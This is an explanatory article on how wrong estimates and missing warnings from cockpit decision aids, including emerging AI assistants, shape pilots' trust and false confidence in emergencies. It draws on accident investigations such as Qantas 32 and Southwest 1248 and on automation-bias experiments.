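# How wrong AI estimates and missing warnings affect pilots' confidence in automated advice during emergencies

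## Automated advice in an emergency and the kinds of confidence involved

A decision aid is any system that gives a pilot an estimate, a warning or a recommendation. Most aids in today's cockpits apply fixed rules written by engineers. Some newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. Aids can help most in an emergency, when a crew may face more information than it has time to sort through.

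Decision aids can mislead pilots mainly through wrong estimates and missing warnings. A *wrong estimate* is a value or diagnosis that differs from the truth by enough to change the right decision. A *missing warning* occurs when an aid fails to alert pilots to a danger that is present, either because it didn't detect the danger or because it wasn't designed to look for that kind of danger. Either can leave a pilot with *false confidence*, which is more confidence in a piece of advice, or in a decision based on it, than its chance of being right justifies. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have spent decades studying why people depend on automation too much or too little. Much of what they know about trained pilots comes from aids that predate modern AI.

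### An engine failure after departure

Qantas flight 32 is a well-documented example of how much advice can reach a crew at once. On 4 November 2010 the Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, as it climbed through 7,000 feet, a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. According to Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires, which disabled or degraded systems all over the aircraft.

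The crew's first advice came from the A380's electronic centralised aircraft monitoring system (ECAM), which displays a message when it detects something abnormal and lists the steps of the matching procedure. The first message was for a turbine overheat, and the procedure was to bring the thrust lever to idle and watch for 30 seconds. During that wait the first officer saw a fire warning appear for a second or two, after which the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds started again. The crew decided to shut the engine down, and partway through the shutdown the ECAM displayed another diagnosis, engine failure. The fire warning may well have been right, because the ATSB found that leaking oil had burned for a short time inside the engine's lower cowl.

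The checklists took about 50 minutes. The crew tried to discharge both of the engine's fire extinguisher bottles but never got confirmation that either had worked, though the ATSB later listed only one of the two as having lost its function. They also left some steps undone, and decided not to start any more fuel transfers because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. The second officer went back into the cabin to look and saw fuel leaking from the left wing.

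The crew then needed to know whether the runway was long enough. The extra pilots on the flight deck entered the aircraft's maximum landing weight, the weather and nine failed systems into a landing performance application. It returned "no result" because the distance it calculated was longer than the runway. But the aircraft was 41 tonnes above its maximum landing weight, and when the pilots entered the true weight, the application calculated that it could stop with 100 metres to spare. The calculated distance was shorter for the heavier aircraft because the software applied a safety allowance once for every failed system at or below the maximum landing weight, but only once in total above it.

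The crew used the second answer and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Airbus later calculated that with maximum braking throughout, the A380 could have stopped with 1,700 metres left. So the "no result" was too cautious. A crew that accepted it might have looked for another airport while the aircraft was losing fuel.

The return to Changi was a *diversion*, a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. The crew discussed whether to return immediately, climb or hold, and chose to hold near Changi while they worked through the messages. Some newer aids do part of this comparison for the pilot.

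### Three kinds of aid and where each stands

The ECAM and the landing application are fixed-rule systems, in which engineers decide which conditions produce which message or number. Such systems are in service on airliners and are not AI. A good safety record does not show that a system uses AI. The automatic ground-collision system on F-16 fighters, for example, takes control from the pilot when a crash is imminent. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report that it has saved 13 pilots and contains no machine learning.

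A planner compares several options and scores or ranks them. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a planner in service on small aircraft, can choose an airport and land there by itself when the pilot seems incapacitated. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US regulator, lists weather, wind, runway length and the presence of a control tower among the factors behind its choice. EASA's *Emergency Autoland*, from the European regulator, adds runway width, distance, fuel range and terrain. According to the FAA, the system does not check notices about closed or shortened runways, receive reports of braking conditions, or have information about people or equipment on the runway. Three aircraft types were certified with it in 2020. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the system was first activated in service on 20 December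 2025.

IPAS, a more elaborate planner for airline crews, is still in research. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes the system, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is building to study AI in the cockpit. After a technical fault, IPAS works out what the aircraft needs from an airport, then gives each candidate an overall rating and coloured icons for six groups of factors: distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Pilots can open any airport to see the individual values. Commercial pilots have tried prototypes in simulators. DLR has also tested an AI-based assistant in three phases of flight for the EU-funded JARVIS project, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. Private firms are working on similar aids. FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and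 identify uncertainty, was among 10 finalists from 50 entries in a contest at EASA's September 2026 conference, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), which also reports that EASA had not yet finalised its first AI rules.

Language-model assistants learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary sentences. Stanford University (2026) described one that runs on an iPad, searches checklists and manuals when a pilot spots an anomaly, and returns guidance within seconds. Its developers tried it in a simulator, and US Air Force student test pilots tested it in flight in a Learjet 25. FlightGlobal reported that the analysis of those flights was still under way. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, with documentation and pilot assistance as the intended first uses (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets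 Documentation, Pilot Assistance*).

Crews already have some simpler tools. The aircraft manager Axis Aviation added an AI search function to its crew app in October 2024. AIN's *Axis Adds AI Search Tool to Flight Crew Support App* (2024) reports that the answers include page references to the manuals, so they are at least easy to check. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies with AI cockpit products on the way and found some already on sale for private and other small-aircraft flying. These products range from maintenance-record analysis to collision warning, so those on sale do not necessarily advise pilots in an emergency.

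*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could carry out emergency procedures themselves. It gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks in a simulated light-aircraft cockpit, without the text of the aircraft's handbook. The best model met every goal without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of its runs, and it succeeded on all three attempts for 53.4% of the tasks. Across all the models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the essential outcome of the procedure but left other required items undone. A busy pilot could easily overlook that kind of failure, since the engine is running again and the procedure looks finished. No pilots took part, so the study measures the models' reliability but not how much pilots would trust them.

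### Trust, self-confidence and dependence

Researchers distinguish between several concepts that people treat as one in everyday speech. *Trust* is the pilot's belief that the aid will help in an uncertain situation where something is at stake. *Self-confidence* is the pilot's belief in their own ability to handle the task without the aid. *Dependence* is the behaviour of using the aid, whatever the pilot thinks of it.

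*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, gives the standard account of how these fit together. It treats trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about the machine. This attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to action. In Lee and See's words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine" dependence. A pilot may trust an aid but lack the time to switch it on, or judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter.

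A pilot can doubt an aid and still follow it. The Qantas crew did something close to this. They accepted the landing application's 100-metre margin and flew the approach, but the captain also warned the cabin crew that the aircraft might run off the end of the runway.

A pilot can trust an aid and still keep checking it. On that first in-service Autoland activation, a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado, and the system took over with two fit pilots on board, wrongly broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" to controllers. The operator told AIN that the pilots left it engaged, monitored it, and stood ready to fly by hand. Among the reasons, it cited cloud, icing, mountains and the system's all-or-nothing design, which meant that the crew could not keep some of its help and discard the rest. Pilots with only moderate trust in the system might therefore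 have made the same choice as pilots who trusted it a great deal, and a company statement after a safe landing is weak evidence of what the crew felt at the time.

Safety depends on *calibration*, the match between how sure pilots are and how often they are right. In an invented example, a tool correctly judges whether a runway is long enough on 95 of 100 ordinary flights but on only 60 of 100 flights with several failed systems. A pilot who feels 95% sure of the tool's answer in both situations is well calibrated on the ordinary flights but overconfident by 35 percentage points in the emergencies. One bad outcome does not prove that a pilot was overconfident, because someone who is rightly 95% sure will still be wrong one time in twenty.

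Lee and See apply the same idea to trust. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and it leads to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the automation can do, and it leads to disuse, in which people reject good help. They add that trust should have *resolution*, so that a large change in the aid's ability produces a similarly large change in trust. It should also have *specificity*, attaching to particular functions and particular moments. A pilot with specific trust in Autoland would expect it to avoid known terrain but would not expect it to avoid a closed runway. The same pilot's trust would fall as soon as the GPS signal dropped out, because the system then flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

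Lee and See also divide the grounds for trust into performance (how well the aid has worked), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Performance is a weaker basis for trust in an emergency, because most of an aid's record comes from uneventful flights. Ternus argues that pilots should use a planner routinely so that they learn what it can really do. That seems right, but a long run of good routine advice is weak evidence of how the planner will perform when nine systems fail together.

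People who trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

### Warnings, silence and the errors they invite

*Automation bias* is relying on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following wrong automated advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An *omission error* is failing to notice or act on a problem because the automated aid did not report it.

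A system that either gives a warning or doesn't has four possible outcomes. A wrong estimate isn't one of them, since a distance or a diagnosis is not a yes-or-no signal, but it belongs with them because of the error it can lead a pilot to make.

| Outcome | Is the danger present? | What the aid does | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Warns | None |
| False warning | No | Warns | Commission: acting on a danger that does not exist |
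| Miss (missing warning) | Yes | Stays silent | Omission: carrying on as if all were well |
| Correct silence | No | Stays silent | None |
| Wrong estimate | Either | Gives a wrong value or diagnosis | Commission: building a decision on it |

Flight 32 had two clear hits late in the approach, when alerts for low energy, meaning too little speed and thrust for safety, sounded at about 1,000 and 362 feet. The captain added thrust each time, and Airbus later confirmed that both alerts were genuine. A miss can result from a system's design. Autoland has blind spots, so if a maintenance truck were parked on the runway, the pilot would get no warning even with every part of the system working perfectly. Pilots also can't distinguish a miss from correct silence, whereas a warning or a number gives them something to check.

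The faults and errors are less neatly paired than they appear in the table. A landing-distance figure that leaves out ice is a wrong estimate and also fails to warn of the ice, so a pilot who accepts it commits both errors.

Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an aid gives a warning, from *reliance*, which is taking no action and checking less when the aid is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" for dependence of any kind.) *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures both as percentages. Compliance is the share of the aid's "target present" signals that the screener confirmed, and reliance is the share of its "target absent" signals that the screener accepted. Neither percentage is good or bad by itself. If an aid gives 40 warnings, of which 30 are real, and a pilot acts on 36, compliance is 90%, but at least six of those actions were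 responses to false warnings.

### How researchers measure confidence

Simulator studies mostly measure confidence through rating scales, checking and agreement. The rating scale in the X-ray study was a 12-item questionnaire with statements such as "The system is reliable" and answers from one to seven. Researchers measure checking by recording whether a pilot looks for the information behind a recommendation before accepting it. They measure agreement by counting how often people take the aid's advice or drop their own answer in favour of it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) also reviews physiological measures, including brain activity.

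These measures can disagree because they capture different things. A rating reduces an attitude that shifts over time to a single number, and Kohn and colleagues complain that newcomers to the field too often write their own scales without validating them. Behaviour is easier to observe but harder to interpret. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that one person may use an aid because it seems trustworthy while another uses it despite having a low opinion of it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies in which ratings and behaviour agreed closely and others in which they diverged, including one on a conversational bot whose researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

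*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a 2025 experiment in which rated trust correlated with compliance at 0.59 when the aid displayed its own confidence and at 0.67 when it did not. Differences in trust accounted for about 35 to 45% of the variation in compliance. People who complied more also manoeuvred more safely, so agreeing with an aid is not a fault when the aid is good. A high trust score is also not the same as false confidence, which researchers can detect only by asking pilots how sure they are of a particular decision and comparing the answers with how often such decisions are right.

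## How a wrong estimate leads to a confident wrong decision

A decision aid usually gives its answer as one value, such as a stopping distance, the number of the failed engine or the name of an airport. The assumptions behind that value are in a manual or the software. Mosier (2009) argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that designers who wanted cockpit displays to be easy to use have often hidden the data a pilot would need to retrace the calculation.

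A pilot who reads a stopping distance off a screen starts with that number and adjusts it if something seems wrong, without having to think through wind, weight and braking as they would when working it out from printed charts. People tend to adjust too little from a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

A pilot who already has an answer also searches less for evidence against it, and the signs the pilot does notice are often ambiguous. It is hard to tell from a vibration through the floor which of two engines has failed, but a pilot who has just read "engine 1" may feel it as coming from engine 1. The pilot now seems to have two pieces of evidence, although the second depends on the first. Counting both can make the pilot more confident in a wrong estimate than the aid alone would justify.

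Mosier describes a fatal accident in 1992, when an Airbus A320 hit mountains near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they had selected, the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the intended rate at a normal approach speed. The two settings looked so alike that a quick glance could have reassured the pilots. The error was in the crew's own setting, not in advice from an automated aid.

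### An invented landing with a hidden fault

An invented example shows how much confidence and risk can differ. A runway is 2,400 metres long, and the aid estimates that the aircraft will stop in 2,050 metres. Actual stopping distances follow a normal distribution around that estimate, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 150 metres. The spare runway is 350 metres, or 2.33 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds its average by that much about 1% of the time, so the risk of running off the end is about 1%.

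If a brake fault that the software does not model lengthens the stop by 250 metres, the average landing takes 2,300 metres, which leaves 100 metres spare, or 0.67 standard deviations. The overrun risk is now about 25%, but the screen still shows 2,050 metres. A pilot who is still 99% sure of stopping was well calibrated before the fault but is now overconfident by about 24 percentage points.

Displaying the spread as well as the estimate would not solve this, because the 150-metre spread describes only the ordinary variation between landings, and the fault shifts the whole distribution.

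A pilot who suspects a fault can judge the risk more accurately. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault like this one, and the risk of an overrun is 1% without the fault and 25% with it. The overall risk is then 90% of 1% plus 10% of 25%, or about 3.4%. Next, a brake-pressure reading flickers, as it does on 60% of flights with the fault and 20% of flights without it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to 25%, and the overrun risk rises to about 7%. The pilot's estimate would stay at 3.4% if they dismissed the flicker because the computer had already calculated that the runway was long enough, or at 1% if they had never considered a fault.

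A 7% risk might still be the best option if the alternative is another half hour in the air with a fire on board. But the pilot can only compare the two well if they know the risk is 7%.

### What happens to the pilot's attention

In an influential 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation, and that attention is central to both. A pilot with several competing tasks and an aid that is nearly always right shifts attention from the gauges the aid summarises to tasks that nothing else is handling. This usually does no harm, so the habit grows stronger. When the aid is wrong, the pilot has incomplete information and makes the wrong decision.

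On this account, a pilot may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. A record of where pilots looked would therefore overstate how much they had checked. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that these effects occur in experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove complacency.

The rival explanation is discounting, in which the pilot sees and understands the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight because it conflicts with the automated advice. A designer can help pilots who aren't taking in the gauges by putting the relevant readings next to the advice, but this will do very little for pilots who see the gauges and don't believe them.

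Inattention alone doesn't explain false confidence, though, because a pilot who skipped the check might know it and feel appropriately unsure. The pilot must also not realize that the check was skipped, and an experiment with a false fire message suggests that a memory error can cause this.

### The false engine-fire message

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published the experiment in 1998. Pilots trained on airliners with electronic displays flew a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a pilot's work. According to Aviation Today, the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand of five indicators, besides the alerting system, that could confirm an engine fire. They programmed the alerting system to announce a fire that did not exist.

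Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So ignorance of the right procedure doesn't explain the error.

Mosier recounts that the pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" confirming the fire, but none of those indicators had been present. The same thing happened in a follow-up study the group published in 2001. Mosier calls this effect false coherence, a tendency to see what one expects to see, and suggests that experience can make it worse because an experienced pilot knows exactly what a fire should look like.

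These false memories are the closest the early experiments come to direct evidence of false confidence, but it is unclear when they formed. The pilots may have misread the displays during the flight and acted on what they thought they saw. Or they may have acted on the message alone and falsely remembered the other signs later, when asked to explain their decision. The second possibility is less alarming for the original decision, but it could still do harm in a real emergency, because a crew that wrongly remembers three signs of fire has little reason to reconsider the shutdown, even if the other engine begins to fail.

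Caution might explain some of the shutdowns, since ignoring a real fire can be disastrous, but it can't easily explain all of them, because the pilots themselves rated leaving the engine running as safer. Aviation Today also cites a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. This difference suggests that the aid was a cause of the shutdowns.

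The 1998 team also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling personally accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had described the same link among students and commercial pilots. The evidence from pilots is weak support for having airlines make pilots feel responsible, because the 1998 team found the link in an analysis after the fact, and careful people may simply be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 provides better support. Students whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation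 bias.

### A preference for automation or for action

The fire message recommended acting, while the normal gauges implied that no action was needed. Pilots who followed the message may have preferred the computer, or they may have preferred acting to waiting. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes three scenario studies designed to separate these explanations. The studies also tested whether people discount gauges they have definitely seen. An earlier monitoring experiment had left that question open, although its students followed wrong prompts despite knowing that the gauges were always accurate.

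In the airliner version, students read that they had heard a loud bang and could smell smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. The lower levels were 50% and 80%, and the report gives the top level as 99% in some places and 90% in others. The nearest airport was either close or far. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so an average near zero meant no overall preference.

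The car and reactor versions added a choice between acting and doing nothing. For half of the students, the computer showed a fault but the gauges did not, and for the other half it was the reverse.

| Scenario | Students | Point of disagreement | Average choice | Preference for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70 | Which engine to shut down | 0.01 | Not tested: both sources recommended a shutdown |
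| Car | 69 | Whether to stop immediately for an engine fault | −0.01 | Yes, when stopping was safe |
| Nuclear reactor | 61 | Whether to shut the reactor down | 0.04 | Yes, especially when a missed fault could release radioactivity |

None of the three showed an overall bias toward automation. In the airliner scenario, people mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. But individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which means some people followed the computer in about 6 of the 18 choices and others in about 12.

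In the reactor scenario, students showed a bias toward action, and it made almost no difference which source had raised the alarm. They shut the reactor down in 68% of choices when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges did (converted from averages of 0.36 and −0.38).

"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of this. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports a fault, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show none. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance of a fault is still about 31%. Following the gauges, the more reliable source, would mean leaving the reactor running despite that risk. Shutting it down seems sensible when the alternative could be a release of radioactivity.

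Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they stop before looking at other evidence, which the report calls short-circuited analysis, and not because they discount that evidence. This fits the attentional account, and the scenarios count against the idea that people generally distrust gauges when a computer contradicts them. But the scenarios are only indirect evidence about real cockpits, because the participants were students reading descriptions and didn't have to find the gauge or notice that it mattered. They also had an exact reliability figure for each source, which no pilot gets in an emergency. The error disappeared when the studies removed the need to search, which is good evidence that searching matters but doesn't show how often working pilots fail to do it.

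Pilots' own accounts of conflicting information are similar. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots. They most often reported conflicts about weather, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on a tablet. Most said they acted on the certified system because they trusted it, because they were trained and required to use it, and because it indicated the more hazardous situation. However, these self-reports may not match what pilots actually do, and the pilots in the fire experiment also gave sound answers on paper.

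### Displays that state a condition and displays that command an action

If people lean toward action, a wrong aid could do more damage when it recommends an action than when it only describes a problem. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this in 2001 with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The researchers also varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

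Both displays helped pilots when accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays performed worse than those with no aid. Performance suffered most with command displays and with unfamiliar icing.

The comparison with the unaided group shows that pilots given wrong advice handled the ice less well than they probably would have by themselves. It also gives the fire experiment's central finding some support from a design with a proper baseline, although each group had only nine pilots.

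With a status display, the pilot has to choose a response, and in doing so uses knowledge of the aircraft that might expose the mistake. A command removes that step. This could plausibly explain the difference, and also why unfamiliar icing made things worse, since those pilots had less knowledge with which to check the advice.

Sarter and Schroeder's results favour status displays over command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is a reasonable default, but the choice should also depend on how often the aid is wrong and how little time the pilot has. Suppose a wrong command does three times as much harm as a right one does good. A command display is then worth having only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Many aids exceed that on ordinary flights but may not in an emergency.

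### Southwest Airlines flight 1248

The wrong advice in the fire experiment drew attention to a danger. A wrong estimate can also reassure pilots, and then a preference for the more alarming source does not protect them. On 8 December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737-700 landed in snow at Chicago Midway, ran off the end of the runway and went through two fences onto a road. It struck a car and killed a child inside. The crew had not declared an emergency, but they had to judge whether the runway was long enough, as crews must in many emergencies.

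The NTSB's official investigation report, *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), describes how the pilots worked out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. While the aircraft was in a holding pattern, the first officer entered the weather into a laptop that Southwest called the onboard performance computer. Other pilots had reported good or fair braking on the first half of the runway and poor braking on the second. The software accepted only one condition for the whole runway, so the first officer tried both fair and poor. The software calculated that the aircraft would stop 560 feet (170 metres) before the end with fair braking and 40 feet (12 metres) before the end with poor braking. Southwest allowed a landing with any positive margin.

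Both figures depended on assumptions that the screen did not show. The tailwind was 8 knots, above Southwest's 5-knot limit for poor braking. When the tailwind exceeded the limit, the software calculated the margin for 5 knots but still displayed the actual wind. It highlighted the 8 in red and printed the wind limits at the bottom of the screen, but nothing indicated that the 40-foot margin was for a 5-knot tailwind. For the actual tailwind, the software would have shown in a red block that the runway was 260 feet too short.

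The margins also included reverse thrust, in which the engines direct air forwards to slow the aircraft. Southwest's software counted this for the 737-700 but not for the two older 737 models that the same pilots flew. The crew believed the software never counted it, so they expected reverse thrust to give them several hundred feet in reserve. The airline's manual had encouraged this mistake, because two of its three passages on the subject were wrong until a week before the accident.

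Southwest had also programmed the computer with less cautious performance data than Boeing recommended for slippery runways. With Boeing's data and the actual tailwind, the aircraft would have needed 260 feet more runway than was available even with fair braking, and 2,070 feet more with poor braking.

The crew did not accept the computer's answers blindly. The cockpit recording and later interviews show that the 40-foot margin worried both pilots and that the captain was glad the 5-knot limit would rule out a landing in poor conditions. They agreed to divert to Kansas City or St. Louis if the tailwind exceeded 10 knots or braking was poor along the full length of the runway.

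The pilots misinterpreted the mixed reports. Southwest's policy was to use the worst term in any report, so they should have treated the runway as poor, applied the 5-knot limit and diverted. They did not know about this policy, and the NTSB judged from their behaviour that they took the conditions as closer to fair, which made 560 feet the relevant figure. Four other Southwest 737s had landed on the runway in the previous 21 minutes, and the NTSB thought this had probably influenced the crew too. The captain described the weather as the worst he had experienced but still expected a safe landing.

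A second calculation might have exposed the problem, but Southwest had no procedure for checking the computer's results against an independent source. Most of the Southwest pilots investigators interviewed said their colleagues trusted the computer.

The wrong estimate was only part of the cause. The NTSB's probable cause was the crew's failure to use reverse thrust in time, because their first experience with automatic brakes distracted them. The captain had trouble moving the levers, and the first officer began deploying the reversers about 15 seconds after touchdown. In the NTSB's simulations, maximum reverse thrust from two seconds after touchdown until the aircraft stopped would have left 271 feet of runway, but Southwest's routine reverse-thrust procedure would have taken the aircraft about 1,351 feet past the end. So even a landing flown by the airline's normal method would probably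 have overrun a runway that the computer had shown as long enough.

The NTSB listed the computer's design among the contributing factors. It concluded that the pilots might have diverted if they had seen the margin for the real wind or had known that the figures already included reverse thrust. It concluded more firmly that Boeing's data would have produced a negative margin in both cases and so required a diversion.

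Many crews at the time had even less information. US rules did not require a new landing-distance check on arrival, and the FAA's *Southwest Airlines Flight 1248, N471WN* reports that half of the operators in a later survey had no policy for making one, even when conditions had deteriorated since departure. After the accident, Southwest changed its software to show no margin when the tailwind exceeds the limit and to add 15% to the calculated landing distance. The screen had listed 5,826 feet of runway, so the fair-braking result implied a landing distance of 5,266 feet. Adding 15% makes that 6,056 feet, more than the runway length, and would alone have ruled out the landing.

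## How a missing warning is taken as a sign of safety

The Southwest crew saw a number small enough to worry them. A pilot whose aid has missed a danger gets no such prompt from it, and has to judge how reliably the absence of a warning indicates safety.

A missing warning is evidence only about the dangers an aid monitors. A silent smoke detector in the cargo hold is evidence against a fire there, but not against a fire in an engine. Few people would confuse the two when each detector monitors one danger. They are easier to confuse with an aid that reduces dozens of inputs to a list of messages or a recommended airport, because the pilot may have forgotten, or never learned, which inputs it uses.

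An aid can miss a danger that it does monitor (a *detection failure*), perhaps because a sensor has drifted or a reading stops just short of the alert threshold. It can also miss a danger that engineers never built it to consider (a *coverage gap*). Autoland, for example, was not built to consider whether a runway is closed. In a test with professional pilots, a diversion planner had a coverage gap because its model left out the traffic at Hanover. Better sensors reduce detection failures but don't close coverage gaps. If a language-model assistant fails to report a power loss, the pilot may be unable to tell which kind of failure has happened, since there may be no fixed list of monitored conditions to consult.

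### What silence is worth

In an invented example, the fuel figures do not quite add up, and the pilot puts the chance of a leak at 30%. The aid detects 95% of leaks and gives a false warning on 5% of flights without one. Out of 1,000 flights like this, 300 have a leak, and the aid warns on 285 of them and stays silent on 15. Of the 700 without a leak, it warns falsely on 35 and stays silent on 665. The aid is therefore silent on 680 flights, and 15 of those have a leak. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

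P(leak | silence) = (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.015 ÷ 0.680 ≈ 2.2%

Silence from a working leak detector should greatly reassure the pilot. But suppose 300 of 1,000 flights have a leak and the aid does not monitor for leaks. It is silent on all 1,000 flights, so the risk of a leak is still 30%. A pilot who treats this silence as if it came from a working detector understates the risk about fourteenfold.

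Pilots will often be unsure whether an aid monitors for a particular danger, and even slight doubt should affect how they interpret a missing warning. If there is a 10% chance that the aid does not monitor for leaks, the risk of a leak when it gives no warning is about 6%, nearly three times the risk with an aid that certainly does. If that chance is 50%, the risk is about 19%. Raising the aid's detection rate from 95% to 99% cuts the risk from 2.2% to 0.4% when the pilot is certain that it monitors for leaks, but only from 6.1% to 4.7% when there is a 10% chance that it does not. A pilot deciding how much reassurance to take from a missing warning may therefore need the list of monitored conditions more than the detection rate.

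Experience is a poor substitute for that list. If a danger arises on one flight in 1,000 and an aid never warns of it, the absence of a warning will still be correct on 99.9% of flights. A pilot could use the aid for years and find no reason to doubt it.

### A monitoring aid that missed six events

In the monitoring experiment in the NASA report, Skitka tested whether people still look at the gauges when they get no message. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, using a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint, when a gauge entered its red zone, or when three gauges did so together. There were 100 such events. Half of the students worked without help, and the other half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response.

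The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid might make both kinds of error, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. A later training study tested stronger cautions. The scoring was lenient. An unannounced event counted as missed only if the student did nothing, because pressing even the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something.

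| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 40% of the six events, while those without it missed almost none, so the events were not hard to see. Many students with the aid also followed instructions they could have seen were wrong by checking an accurate gauge, and nine of the 39 in this analysis followed all six of these instructions.

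Yet the aid improved performance overall. Participants with it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Its advantage would disappear if each of those 12 events mattered nearly twice as much as an ordinary one. That could easily happen in a cockpit, where the event an aid fails to announce may be the only one that day that matters. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. The NASA figures show this for the events on which the aid failed, but participants with the aid did better across all 100.

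The NASA report also contains two errors that affect how to read the result. In one, its discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy. The 2.44 is probably right, because the totals in the table add up exactly if the students caught 3.56 unannounced events and resisted 2.08 wrong instructions. The 65% matches the rate of commission errors (3.92 out of six), so it may be that rate reported by mistake.

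The other error concerns whether students who thought the aid more reliable made more mistakes. According to the report's text, those who considered it most reliable were the least likely to err, but its table of correlations shows the opposite. Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). The table fits the other results, since students also made more errors if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy or that they could hand over responsibility to it. But the students gave their estimates afterwards, and those who checked the gauges more would have caught, and so reported, more of the aid's failures. The correlations therefore don't establish whether doubt about the aid was a cause or a result of checking.

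On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Anyone who expected it to miss nearly one event in five had good reason to keep watching the gauges, but many of the students did not watch closely enough. So people can depend on an aid's silence even when they underrate its reliability. The experiment is also better evidence of reduced checking than of false confidence, because nobody asked the students during a silence how sure they were that all was well.

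### Aids that people know will miss things

Skitka's aid missed few events. Other researchers have built aids that fail far more often and told people which kind of failure to expect. Their studies test Meyer's theory (2001, 2004) that false warnings reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. If the two effects are separate, a designer could cut false warnings without making crews less watchful when the aid is silent. But if false warnings also reduce reliance, an aid that gives many of them might keep people checking the gauges even when it is silent, leaving them less attention for everything else.

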